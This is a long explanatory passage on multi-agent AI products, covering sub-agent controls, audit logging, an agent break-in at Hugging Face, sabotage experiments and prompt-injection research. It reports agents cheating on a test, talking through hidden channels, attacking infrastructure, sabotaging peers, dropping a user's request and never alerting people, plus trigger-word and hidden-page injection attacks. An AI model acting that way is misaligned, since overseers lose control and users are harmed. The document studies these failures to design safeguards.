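OpenAI's main example is the review of a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. The developer sends the change and asks for three agents to look for incorrect code, security problems and missing tests. The root agent then has to reconcile their findings and list the problems in order of priority, with file names and line numbers.

Suppose the heat-pump shopping service is changing the page where customers view their invoices. The root agent calls spawn_agent, the first of its six actions, three times. Each call creates a sub-agent and gives it a task, and the root agent chooses how much of the conversation to copy to it. The root agent then calls wait_agent to wait for updates from the other agents.

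The correctness agent finishes first and reports that the new page no longer supports an old invoice format. The root agent passes this on to the tests agent with send_message, which queues a message without starting a new turn. The security agent then reports that the page might show invoices to people who haven't logged in. The root agent uses followup_task to ask the correctness agent to check whether this can happen. The correctness agent then starts a new turn with its earlier context intact.

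The root agent can call list_agents to see the whole tree, with each agent's status and latest task. If the tests agent is still writing tests for the old format, the root agent can call interrupt_agent to stop it without deleting its context. Finally, the root agent writes the review.

Any of the three sub-agents could also have created others. For example, the security agent might have needed a helper to try out an attack, but under the default limit the helper couldn't have run while all three original sub-agents were active.

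### What the limits cover

By default, up to three sub-agents can be active at once across the whole tree, not counting the root agent. Developers can change this limit, and OpenAI sets no maximum. The usual setting for capping tool calls, max_tool_calls, doesn't work in this mode. The July version of OpenAI's guide already included the default of three and the lack of limits on the tree's depth and the total number of sub-agents.

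Three sub-agents at once can add up to a large number. If each task takes two minutes and a new sub-agent starts whenever another finishes, each slot gets through 30 sub-agents in an hour, so the run creates 90. In general, when all the slots stay full:

sub-agents created = number of slots × length of run ÷ length of task

If the tasks take 20 seconds each, the same three slots can run 540 sub-agents in an hour. Even a limit of one sub-agent at a time would allow 180. If each of the 90 sub-agents in the first example made 20 web searches, the run would make 1,800 searches, and there is no cap on tool calls to prevent this. The limit on active sub-agents controls how fast a run can grow, so it helps only if a person or program is ready to stop the run.

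A developer can ask the model to create fewer sub-agents. One of OpenAI's suggested instructions tells it not to create any unless the user explicitly asks for sub-agents, delegation or parallel work. The model could misread or ignore this instruction, and OpenAI's guide gives no figures for how often it obeys. The guide also doesn't mention any safety tests of the mode.

OpenAI also adds its own instructions to every run. Developers can read them in the documentation but can't edit or remove them. Under these instructions, agents can create sub-agents, which can create more, and every agent is described as equally capable and having the same tools. A developer who wants only one layer of sub-agents therefore has to add an instruction that sub-agents must not create others.

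Developers have firmer control over functions in their own programs. For example, an agent can only request a refund for a customer, and the shop's program has to carry it out. The program could refuse all refunds, or refuse every request after the 200th. But OpenAI runs tools such as web search on its own servers, and it also creates sub-agents there without needing approval from the developer's program.

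Every agent can use all the tools in the developer's request. If the root agent has a function for publishing the finished review, the tests agent has it too. The shop's program can still check the name of the agent that made a call and publish only when the name is /root. A rule based on a sub-agent's name would be less reliable, because the model picks those names.

The program could also count sub-agents as it receives the record of each one being created, and end the run after the 20th. Some of OpenAI's sample programs time out after four minutes. The guide doesn't specify whether the agents stop working, or the charges stop, when a program disconnects.

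### What a developer can record

OpenAI labels each agent's activity with its name, which makes it possible to work out who did what.

| Part of the run | What the developer can read |
|---|---|
| The tree | Each agent's name and position |
| Actions such as spawning and interrupting | The action, the agent that took it and the result |
| Calls to the developer's functions | The whole request and the result |
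| Messages between agents | The sender and recipient, but not the text |
| Reasoning | Nothing, because OpenAI encrypts it and doesn't offer summaries in this mode |

This is much more than xAI gives Grok's customers, who by default don't receive sub-agents' tool calls. OpenAI's sample programs also print each sub-agent's text next to its name, so developers can read at least some of what sub-agents write. However, the guide shows a sub-agent's message to the root agent encrypted, and it doesn't make clear how much of a sub-agent's report developers can also read as ordinary text.

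The developer also has to save the records. In OpenAI's code-review example, the program extracts only the root agent's final answer. Anyone who copied it without changes would get the review but have no saved record of how the agents produced it.

### Explaining a missed bug

Suppose the agents approve the change to the invoice page. A week later, a customer discovers that she can open other people's invoices by changing a number in the web address.

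The root agent may have told the security agent to check only the payment code. Or the security agent may have had the right task but never opened the file that controls who can see an invoice. Or the security agent may have reported the flaw, and the root agent left it out. The shop needs to know which happened, because better instructions for the root agent would fix the first problem but might do nothing about the second.

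If the agents read files through the shop's own function, an investigator can see that the security agent never opened the permissions file, but not whether the root agent had told it to look elsewhere. In OpenAI's example, the record of a sub-agent's creation does show in readable form how much of the conversation the sub-agent received. If the security agent received all of it, it at least had the developer's original request. Its readable text might also show whether it had found the flaw.

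OpenAI's servers can decrypt the missing task, since they have to give the sub-agent a readable version. But OpenAI may not have kept a copy. Some of its sample programs turn off storage of the response, and if the shop's program does the same, the encrypted text in the shop's own records could be the only copy left. The shop therefore has good reason to save the encrypted messages, even though it can't read them.

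The exact wording of a task can matter a great deal. In a case OpenAI reported in October 2026, an agent loosened a requirement to "as appropriate" when it handed a job to a sub-agent, and OpenAI traced the change (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026).

To explain an error of this kind, a trace needs to contain:

- the exact task that each agent received, and who assigned it
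- the rest of the agent's context when it made the mistake
- its tool calls and their results, in order
- its full report, and what the agent above it did with that report

An agent's context is hard to reconstruct because OpenAI's servers automatically compress it when it grows too long, separately for each agent. The security agent might have read the permissions file early on and lost the important line during compression. A list of the files it opened would then be misleading about what was still in its context.

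The shop could recover some of the missing information by adding a function called record_task and telling every agent to call it before assigning work. The developer can read function calls, so the tasks would appear in the shop's records. But the model would write each task twice, and the two versions might not match.

Alternatively, the shop's own code could send three separate requests, one for each kind of review. There would be exactly three reviewers, each with a task the shop had written. The shop would have to program any follow-up questions itself, which is some of the work that multi-agent mode saves. That extra work seems reasonable for a routine review with the same three parts every time. OpenAI advises against multi-agent mode when a developer needs a fixed sequence of steps.

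### Encrypted tasks in Codex

Much of the public argument about encryption has been about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which keeps a log on the programmer's computer. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, which describes Codex before the change, the tool created sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked, and it let the user open a sub-agent's thread and steer or stop the sub-agent.

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI began encrypting the first tasks, later messages and follow-up tasks sent to sub-agents in the newer version of Codex's multi-agent system (Vaughan, *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, 2026). In an example from *Codex Is Still Open Source, but You Can No Longer See What* (2026), the log used to contain a readable instruction to review changes to the login system and report anything that had stopped working. It now contains a string of characters that only OpenAI can decrypt. Developers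 can still see the commands the sub-agent ran, the files it changed and the result it returned. In July, OpenAI also removed the previews of encrypted tasks.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, the encryption applied to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, but not to the smallest, Luna. Several developers reported that sub-agents failed to start work because the system couldn't decrypt their tasks, sometimes even when both agents used the same model. So the change could cause errors as well as make them harder to investigate.

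Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, complained about the lost audit trail in *Regression* (2026), which he posted on GitHub as ignatremizov. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes his proposed compromise, in which OpenAI would still deliver the encrypted message to the sub-agent, but Codex would also save a readable copy on the programmer's computer.

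An article on the French site Developpez, *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions échangées*, quotes Remizov as saying that nobody wants to build Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, and then be unable to audit it. Another developer called the lack of transparency catastrophic, and some developers had stopped using sub-agents.

Companies can restrict Codex's actions even if they can't read its tasks. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes rules that users can't override, including a list of commands that Codex may run. A rule against deleting a database would help whether the root agent asked for the deletion or the sub-agent misunderstood. It wouldn't help with the missed invoice bug, because the agents there did nothing forbidden.

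OpenAI's *Agents API* describes a service that runs the software behind Codex on OpenAI's servers for developers. The service has a separate multi-agent mode with its own rules. The documentation of 27 October 2026 sets the default at six active sub-agents. Developers can inspect each sub-agent's history and find out which agent ran a particular command. They can see text from messages between agents "when available", but not a full transcript. A completed "wait" action in the records doesn't mean that the sub-agent has finished its task.

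Sub-agents in this service can't call functions in the developer's own program, so the shop couldn't use those functions to check and refuse a sub-agent's requests the way it can in the Responses API.

### Why encrypt the messages?

OpenAI gave no reason when it made the change to Codex. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may want to stop competitors from copying its models through distillation, which may also be xAI's reason. Good instructions to sub-agents would be valuable training data for a company whose model delegates badly. The Decoder also suggests that OpenAI may be protecting its customers' privacy. OpenAI's API already encrypts unfinished work, so that a customer's program can send it back with the next request and OpenAI doesn't have to store it in readable form.

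Remizov's proposal would work well if the task is hidden to protect privacy. The log on the programmer's computer already contains commands, code and results, so a readable copy of the task would expose little more. If the task is hidden to prevent distillation, a readable copy would defeat the purpose, because competitors who use Codex could read it too.

The exception for Luna is weak evidence that the encryption is meant to prevent distillation. People who use a small model need privacy as much as anyone else, but a competitor would gain less by copying it. However, Luna may have been using the older version of Codex's multi-agent system, and the mode in the Responses API encrypts messages for every model that supports it.

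OpenAI already encrypted models' reasoning before June. *Codex Is Still Open Source, but You Can No Longer See What* argues that a task differs from reasoning because it sets another agent to work, whereas reasoning stays within one model. This is a good argument, because someone investigating an accident on a building site would want to know what the foreman had ordered, but could probably manage without knowing what he had been thinking.

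OpenAI could reduce the problem without publishing every task. After a serious error, a customer could send OpenAI the encrypted records of that run, and OpenAI could return the readable text. A competitor would learn very little from one run. The customer would still depend on OpenAI's cooperation, which might be awkward if the two companies were arguing over who should pay for the damage.

### Setting harder limits

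The database company ClickHouse has a similar beta feature with stricter limits. According to ClickHouse's *Subagents*, sub-agents can be nested at most five levels below the root agent. Each agent can list up to 10 sub-agents, a run can load up to 50 different ones, and a request can include up to 100 sub-agent configurations.

A depth limit keeps every agent fairly close to the original request. Suppose the shop tells its agents not to contact customers, and each hand-over has a 90% chance of passing that instruction on. The instruction would reach an agent five levels down about 59% of the time, and an agent ten levels down about 35% of the time. ClickHouse rules out the ten-level chain, while OpenAI leaves the depth to the model.

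ClickHouse's limits still may not cap the total work. They restrict which sub-agents an agent can call, but ClickHouse doesn't document a limit on how many times the agent can call each one. An agent with a single sub-agent on its list might call it 200 times.

ClickHouse also silently skips a sub-agent if someone has deleted it or the user doesn't have access to it. If the shop's security reviewer were skipped, the system could produce a review without a security check. A trace would need to list the skipped reviewer, as well as the agents that ran, for anyone to understand what had gone wrong.

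To limit the total number of sub-agents, a product has to count every one created during a run, as Claude Code's workflows do with their limit of 1,000. OpenAI could offer a similar setting. A developer who never needs more than a few reviewers could set it to 10, and the model would have to finish the review with the agents it had. Some difficult reviews would be left incomplete, but the developer could look at them and decide whether to pay for more agents.

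## How copies of one model behave as a group

If a product runs twenty copies of one model, all twenty may make the same mistake at once, or one may lead the others into it. Anthropic's experiments in August 2026 and a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed both patterns, though neither involved an ordinary product with an orchestrator.

### Many copies, one choice

In another experiment from the project that included the hidden-profile and lying-scout tests, Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a browser-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and could post on a shared forum. In an early version, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop".

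Agents that share a model and a prompt differ very little, so they can end up making the same choices. In a writing workshop, several agents gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. In another group, each agent had to make something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Thirty programmers working in separate rooms would almost never make such similar choices. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could have compared notes.

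Identical behaviour does more damage when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second, which helps an agent only if the others don't do the same. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Suppose twenty sub-agents look up heat pumps on one manufacturer's website, which accepts 60 requests a minute. If each retries every second, they send 1,200 requests a minute and 95% of them fail. Ordinary software could prevent this by queuing the requests. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on rules, but expects the results to depend on the model and its instructions.

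An orchestrator usually gives its sub-agents different tasks, which should make them behave less alike. Anthropic also expects copies to vary more outside the laboratory, but still less than people would in the same situation.

Copies can divide work well without an orchestrator. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a forum for coordination and a separate agent to judge the findings. Coordinating agents running its Mythos Preview model found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were outside the code that the separate agents had been told to search, and without those, the two methods found a similar number per token. However, only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The coordinating agents didn't all stay alike, as they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds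 of flaw.

### Three agents with contradictory orders

In the experiment on conflict, Anthropic told three instances of one model, each running in Claude Code, to rewrite the same Python program in another language. Each instance got a different language and did not know about the others. Each had its own virtual machine, but the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

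Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept finding and stopping rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. An Opus 4.8 agent gave one of these scripts a harmless-looking name so that the others wouldn't find it.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that agreed to a truce had often worked out that the others had conflicting instructions, not hostile intentions. Many then removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in.

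The 98% figure is based only on how the episodes ended. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked the others out and only later reversed this. On a company's server, the lockout might have caused damage before the agent reversed it.

A truce can also leave a user without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their own assignments. In one episode, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. A user who had asked for Go would have found that the agents had agreed among themselves to drop that request.

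The experiment had no orchestrator. In a product, a lead agent would normally choose one language before assigning the work. The set-up is closer to two colleagues who each start Claude Code on the same project with different instructions. Each session has its own lead agent, and neither has authority over the other. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

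In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI later gave outside researchers access to the agents' messages and reasoning. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

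The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox. Some tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model.

Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages in a store of software packages that all the sandboxes used. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there in five days. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the unsolved 22%.

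By then the agents could produce the answers the test asked for, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way. They began to look for information about the scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might have it. Wijk and colleagues report that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and think understanding the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing answers. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions.

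Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and found agents using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the store offline and fixed some of its weaknesses. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had set up a new message board by the next day.

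### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons for joining of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared tools or passwords | 66 |
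| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of the agents treated the attack as a possible way to help with their own tasks, though many were vague about how. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of their analysis, also ran about 5% of the agents involved, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

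Self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the result. One agent appointed itself coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It told other agents to recruit volunteers that were running out of budget. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to it. One agent that had promised to sacrifice its attempt reasoned that it should "obey collective", then tried to delay. It apparently went ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

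The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One carried on anyway, giving its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Peers could therefore restrain an agent as well as encourage it, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack grew joined in.

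None of the agents alerted a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that had considered it. Some had decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

### Collaboration or deference?

OpenAI trains its most capable models to create sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes that the models began improvising other channels because they generalised from this training. Collaboration was useful when they had the tool, so they tried it when they were supposed to work alone. In rare cases this succeeded during training, which reinforced it. In one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

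In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes that OpenAI believes training models to work as sub-agents played an important role in making them defer to other agents. This is stronger than OpenAI's technical report, which describes collaboration, not deference. A collaborative agent might share its notes with an agent it doesn't know but refuse that agent's orders, while a deferential one might drop its own task to carry them out.

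The agent that felt it should obey the collective is evidence for Anderson's stronger version. The table is weaker evidence for it, since only a quarter of the agents joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour.

The agents may also have behaved alike without influencing each other much. They were mostly copies of one model, many had impossible tasks, and all could reach the same package store. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, and that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Anderson points out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents on it were therefore more inclined to join an attack than a typical agent.

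Anderson reports that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission across separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, using public code repositories. He thinks Anthropic probably trains its models as sub-agents in a similar way, but this isn't confirmed. A company could test whether such training causes the coordination by training one version of a model with it and one without, then giving both access to the same message board.

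Sub-agents have to follow some instructions from other agents, or the orchestrator couldn't delegate. But they may also obey agents with no authority over them. On the message board, anyone could post under any name, and one agent impersonated another by accident. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys so that others could verify their messages, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. In a product, ordinary software can label each message with its real sender. OpenAI also plans to train its models to resist manipulation through unverified channels.

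### Would it happen in a product?

The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence about how often agents in products would do something similar. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models ran with reduced safeguards. The test didn't have the filters that block dangerous requests to OpenAI's products, because it was meant to measure what the models could do. According to Anderson, OpenAI had also deliberately switched off monitoring and used models that refused less often.

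OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary tests, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of a real product. Codex's auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. The results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI itself. They also measure individual behaviour, so they don't show whether a bad idea would spread more slowly through a group with the same safeguards.

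The other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which developers can use in OpenAI's multi-agent mode. Agents in products also get impossible tasks. A sub-agent might have to find a noise figure that the manufacturer never published, or open a file without the right password. But it has far less time to look for a workaround than the agents in the test, some of which ran for days.

The agents in the test weren't supposed to communicate, whereas agents in products have official channels. Products therefore have no exact equivalent of the unauthorised message board, but an agent could also use an official channel to cite its peers' behaviour as a reason to break a rule.

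### Can safe agents form an unsafe group?

Anderson argues that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks for other Claude agents. A Kimi swarm might divide a harmful task the same way by accident.

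The problem can also arise without an attacker. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. It extends *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), in which one agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to pay an installer's deposit. Paying has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the homeowner and a 20% chance of costing them 20, so paying immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent asks first, a homeowner who knows which case applies will approve only the good deposit, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 10 = 8. But if the homeowner decides wrongly 40% of the time, asking first is worth only 3.2, and the agent does better by paying immediately.

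When the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve, Agrawal and colleagues prove that it will wait if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Here μ is the value the agent expects from acting, σ is its uncertainty (the standard deviation) and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and less when the person is more error-prone.

A second agent can change the calculation. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. The table shows what one system gains from each choice.

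| | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system is corrigible on its own, because waiting is its best choice when the other is off. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither has a reason to change. But a system that expects the other to act gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. Both may then act without asking, even though each would prefer that both wait.

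Under the paper's definition, a group is incorrigible if even one stable outcome of this kind exists. This standard is strict, and it doesn't measure how often agents would reach such an outcome. The two systems also serve rival countries, whereas agents in a product work for the same user.

Agrawal and colleagues' main model is closer to an AI product because all the agents share the same payoff. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, corrigible agents always form a corrigible group. Agrawal and colleagues call this result "knife-edge" because it can fail when the actions affect each other's value.

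Suppose one agent might pay the deposit and another might order the heat pump. Each expects its own action to be worth 6, with σ = 4 and β = 1, so each will wait as long as that value is no more than 16 / 2 = 8. Now suppose doing both adds another 5, because the house will be warm before winter. If the first agent expects the second to order the pump without asking, paying the deposit becomes worth 11, which is above the limit of 8, so the first agent also acts without asking. The second agent can reason the same way about the first.

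This depends on the person making mistakes. If the person always chooses the best option and the agents know what every option is worth, waiting is never worse than acting, however the actions combine. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) also identifies beliefs that lead an agent to stay corrigible when it faces an adversary. Language models don't usually choose actions by working through equations like these. The proofs show that testing agents one at a time can miss a problem, but they don't show that any particular product has it.

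### What an orchestrator can prevent

An orchestrator removes some of the causes of these failures. It can give every branch a different name, choose one programming language, and ask the homeowner about the deposit and the pump together. Neither agent then has to guess what the other will do.

But telling agents to obey a leader may not be enough. In some versions of Anthropic's game experiment, researchers named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were bad with every prompt. An orchestrator in a product has more control if the software lets it create, direct and stop the other agents. That control also makes its mistakes more serious. The coordinator on OpenAI's message board was quite good at delegating, and it used that skill to organise cheating.

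Separate environments help only if agents can't interfere with each other through something they share. The three rival programmers had their own machines but came into contact on the fourth, as OpenAI's sandboxed agents did through the package store. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that were each trying to maximise their own profit fixed prices in private messages. When Anthropic removed all direct channels between them, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A company that isolates its sub-agents therefore also needs to check what they can do through shared folders, accounts and websites.

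Newer models coordinate better in some ways. With 80 agents building the game, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but completed few of them. Newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by having agents keep to their own files, which avoids conflicts but involves little collaboration. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

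A more capable model can also do more harm before it agrees to a truce. The Mythos models often locked other agents out first. Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor aligning each agent individually automatically leads to good coordination. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also highly capable.

Anderson recommends that a different model, ideally from a different family, monitor the agents. Whatever misleads the agents may also mislead a monitor that is another copy of the same model. A different model could still make the same mistake, but it would be less likely to.

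Sub-agents could also have a direct way to alert a person. Claude Code's sub-agents can't ask the user questions, so their concerns normally go through the agent that created them. This keeps twenty agents from interrupting the user, but it doesn't help when that agent is the problem. A separate button for reporting serious concerns would let the agent assigned to pay the deposit warn the homeowner that nobody had approved the payment.

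## What a new sub-agent inherits

When an agent creates a sub-agent, the product's software determines what the sub-agent starts with. The software can pass on context, which is text the sub-agent can read, such as instructions, the conversation so far and notes from memory. It can also pass on authority, which is what the sub-agent can do with its tools, passwords, logged-in accounts and files.

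A sub-agent has to guess when it inherits too little from its parent, but inheriting too much can help an attack spread. If the parent has read a web page containing a malicious instruction, every sub-agent that gets a copy of the parent's conversation also gets the instruction, and can carry it out with any tool it has inherited.

The table compares sub-agents in Claude Code with those in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. The OpenClaw column describes sub-agents that hold a continuing conversation.

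| | OpenClaw sub-agent | Claude Code sub-agent | Claude Code fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | All of it | None, only a task description | All of it |
| Standing instructions | The parent's instruction and tool files | Usually the project's instruction files | The same as the parent's |
| Tools | All except four for managing sessions | Most, unless the user restricts them | The same as the parent's |
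| Access to accounts and services | The parent's logins, as a fallback | Whatever the inherited tools connect to | The same as the parent's |

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, advises putting every file path, error message and decision a sub-agent needs into its task description. A fork doesn't need these details repeated because it already has the whole conversation. It also costs less than a fresh sub-agent that needs the same context, since it can reuse text that the system has already processed. By default, Claude can start forks without the user asking, so sub-agents may inherit the whole conversation without the user having chosen this.

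### What researchers found in OpenClaw

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, model a multi-agent system as a tree. Each sub-agent has one parent, a role such as searching or checking, and a set of resources that the role needs. It inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part, or none. The model has three security rules:

- **Memory:** a child may hold only the parts of its parent's memory that its setting allows.
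- **Resources:** a sub-agent may use only the tools and services its role needs.
- **Termination:** only an agent's parent or the root agent may stop it, unless someone has explicitly authorised another agent to do so.

Cai and colleagues assume that an attacker has already taken control of one agent, for example through a malicious email, and examine how far the damage can spread. If every agent copies its full memory to its children, an instruction planted in the root agent reaches every descendant created afterwards. In the 40-agent tree described earlier, one injection would reach all 39 sub-agents.

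The researchers tested OpenClaw with mostly default settings but turned on command-line access. To test memory, they told the main agent to report the contents of a particular file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. When they sent "popcorn" to the sub-agent, it also reported the file's contents.

In a test of resources, a sub-agent received instructions unrelated to its original task. It ran a disguised program and set the program to start at every login. OpenClaw neither blocked these steps nor asked the user about them.

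In another test, one sub-agent reported the price of bitcoin every half hour and a second tracked it continuously. A user told the first to stop the second, and it did, although it wasn't the second agent's parent. In a product, a hijacked agent could stop the agent checking its work in the same way. Cai and colleagues attribute the termination to the agent's reasoning rather than to a separate tool call. But some software must have stopped the second agent, and a developer would need to know which software to block such requests.

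The last test was about information that goes out of date. The main agent read a shared file marked "safe", but a sub-agent changed the mark to "compromised" before the main agent recorded its verdict, so the record still showed the file as verified. Ordinary programs have this problem too, and it would occur even if the sub-agent had inherited nothing. Inheritance adds a more serious version, in which the parent finds and deletes a malicious instruction but sub-agents it created earlier still have their copies.

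Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax, and all five were vulnerable. This supports their view that the weaknesses come from OpenClaw's software, not from one company's model. But they don't report how many attempts they made or how many succeeded. They also gave the agents the instructions directly, whereas a real attacker would first have to get a model to obey a hostile page or message. Newer models may be better at resisting such pages and messages, but the software would still copy the conversation.

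The study also examined two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero. Their sub-agents start from a prompt written for their role, so an injection spreads only if the parent includes it in that prompt. Neither has sub-agents with continuing conversations, which rules out the termination attack. However, neither limits resources by role, and corrections from the parent don't reach children that are already running. Cai and colleagues conclude that the two are safer mainly because they have fewer features, so adding features could introduce the same weaknesses.

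Users run OpenClaw themselves, while a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI controls the software behind its agents and can fix a flaw for every customer at once. But any company whose product creates sub-agents has to make the same choices about what to copy to them and what to restrict.

### One web page, two sub-agents

Suppose the homeowner's orchestrator can send email and open files on their computer. It creates a sub-agent to read a shop's page about a heat pump. The page contains hidden instructions for AI agents to email the customer's financial documents to an outside address.

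If the sub-agent inherits everything and obeys the hidden text, it can find a mortgage statement, email it, and then return an ordinary report about the pump. If the orchestrator receives only this report, the email might go undetected unless another check catches it.

The attack can also spread if the sub-agent copies the hidden text into its report or into tasks for its own sub-agents. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on keeping the parts of agent systems apart, describes experiments in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which models that resisted a malicious instruction when it reached them directly always complied when another agent made the request.

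Now suppose the sub-agent's only tool opens this one page, and its task contains nothing private. The sub-agent has to return the pump's price, its heat output at −10°C, its noise in decibels, and whether the heat output figure is measured, estimated or missing. Ordinary software rejects any report that doesn't fit this form.

A sub-agent that obeys the hidden text now has no documents to steal and no way to send any out. It can't pass the instruction to the orchestrator either, because the form has no room for sentences. But if the hidden text told it to report 35 decibels instead of 55, the homeowner might still buy a noisy pump. The orchestrator could reduce this risk by sending another sub-agent to check the manufacturer's page.

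The restrictions limit the damage hidden text can do, but the text will still fool the sub-agent about as often. When it does, the homeowner could lose private documents in the first design but only gets a wrong number in the second.

The form's main drawback is that it leaves out information nobody anticipated. A sub-agent could mark a retailer's figure as estimated, but it couldn't explain that the retailer had based the estimate on a smaller pump. Requiring an exact quotation for each number would preserve that caveat, but it would also give the hidden text a way to reach the orchestrator. A product could avoid this by showing the quotation to the homeowner and keeping it out of the orchestrator's context.

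Claude Code lets sub-agents report in ordinary prose, and its software scans each report before the parent reads it. According to Anthropic, the scan looks for text that imitates Claude Code's own system messages or mentions permission settings. It alters imitations so that Claude reads them as ordinary text, and it adds a warning line to some reports, but never removes anything. A header also marks any instructions in the report as not coming from the user. These measures would probably miss an instruction that looked like normal advice, such as a suggestion to email a supplier some documents for a quote. Anthropic warns that the scan is no substitute for restricting what a sub-agent can reach.

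### No more authority than the parent and the task

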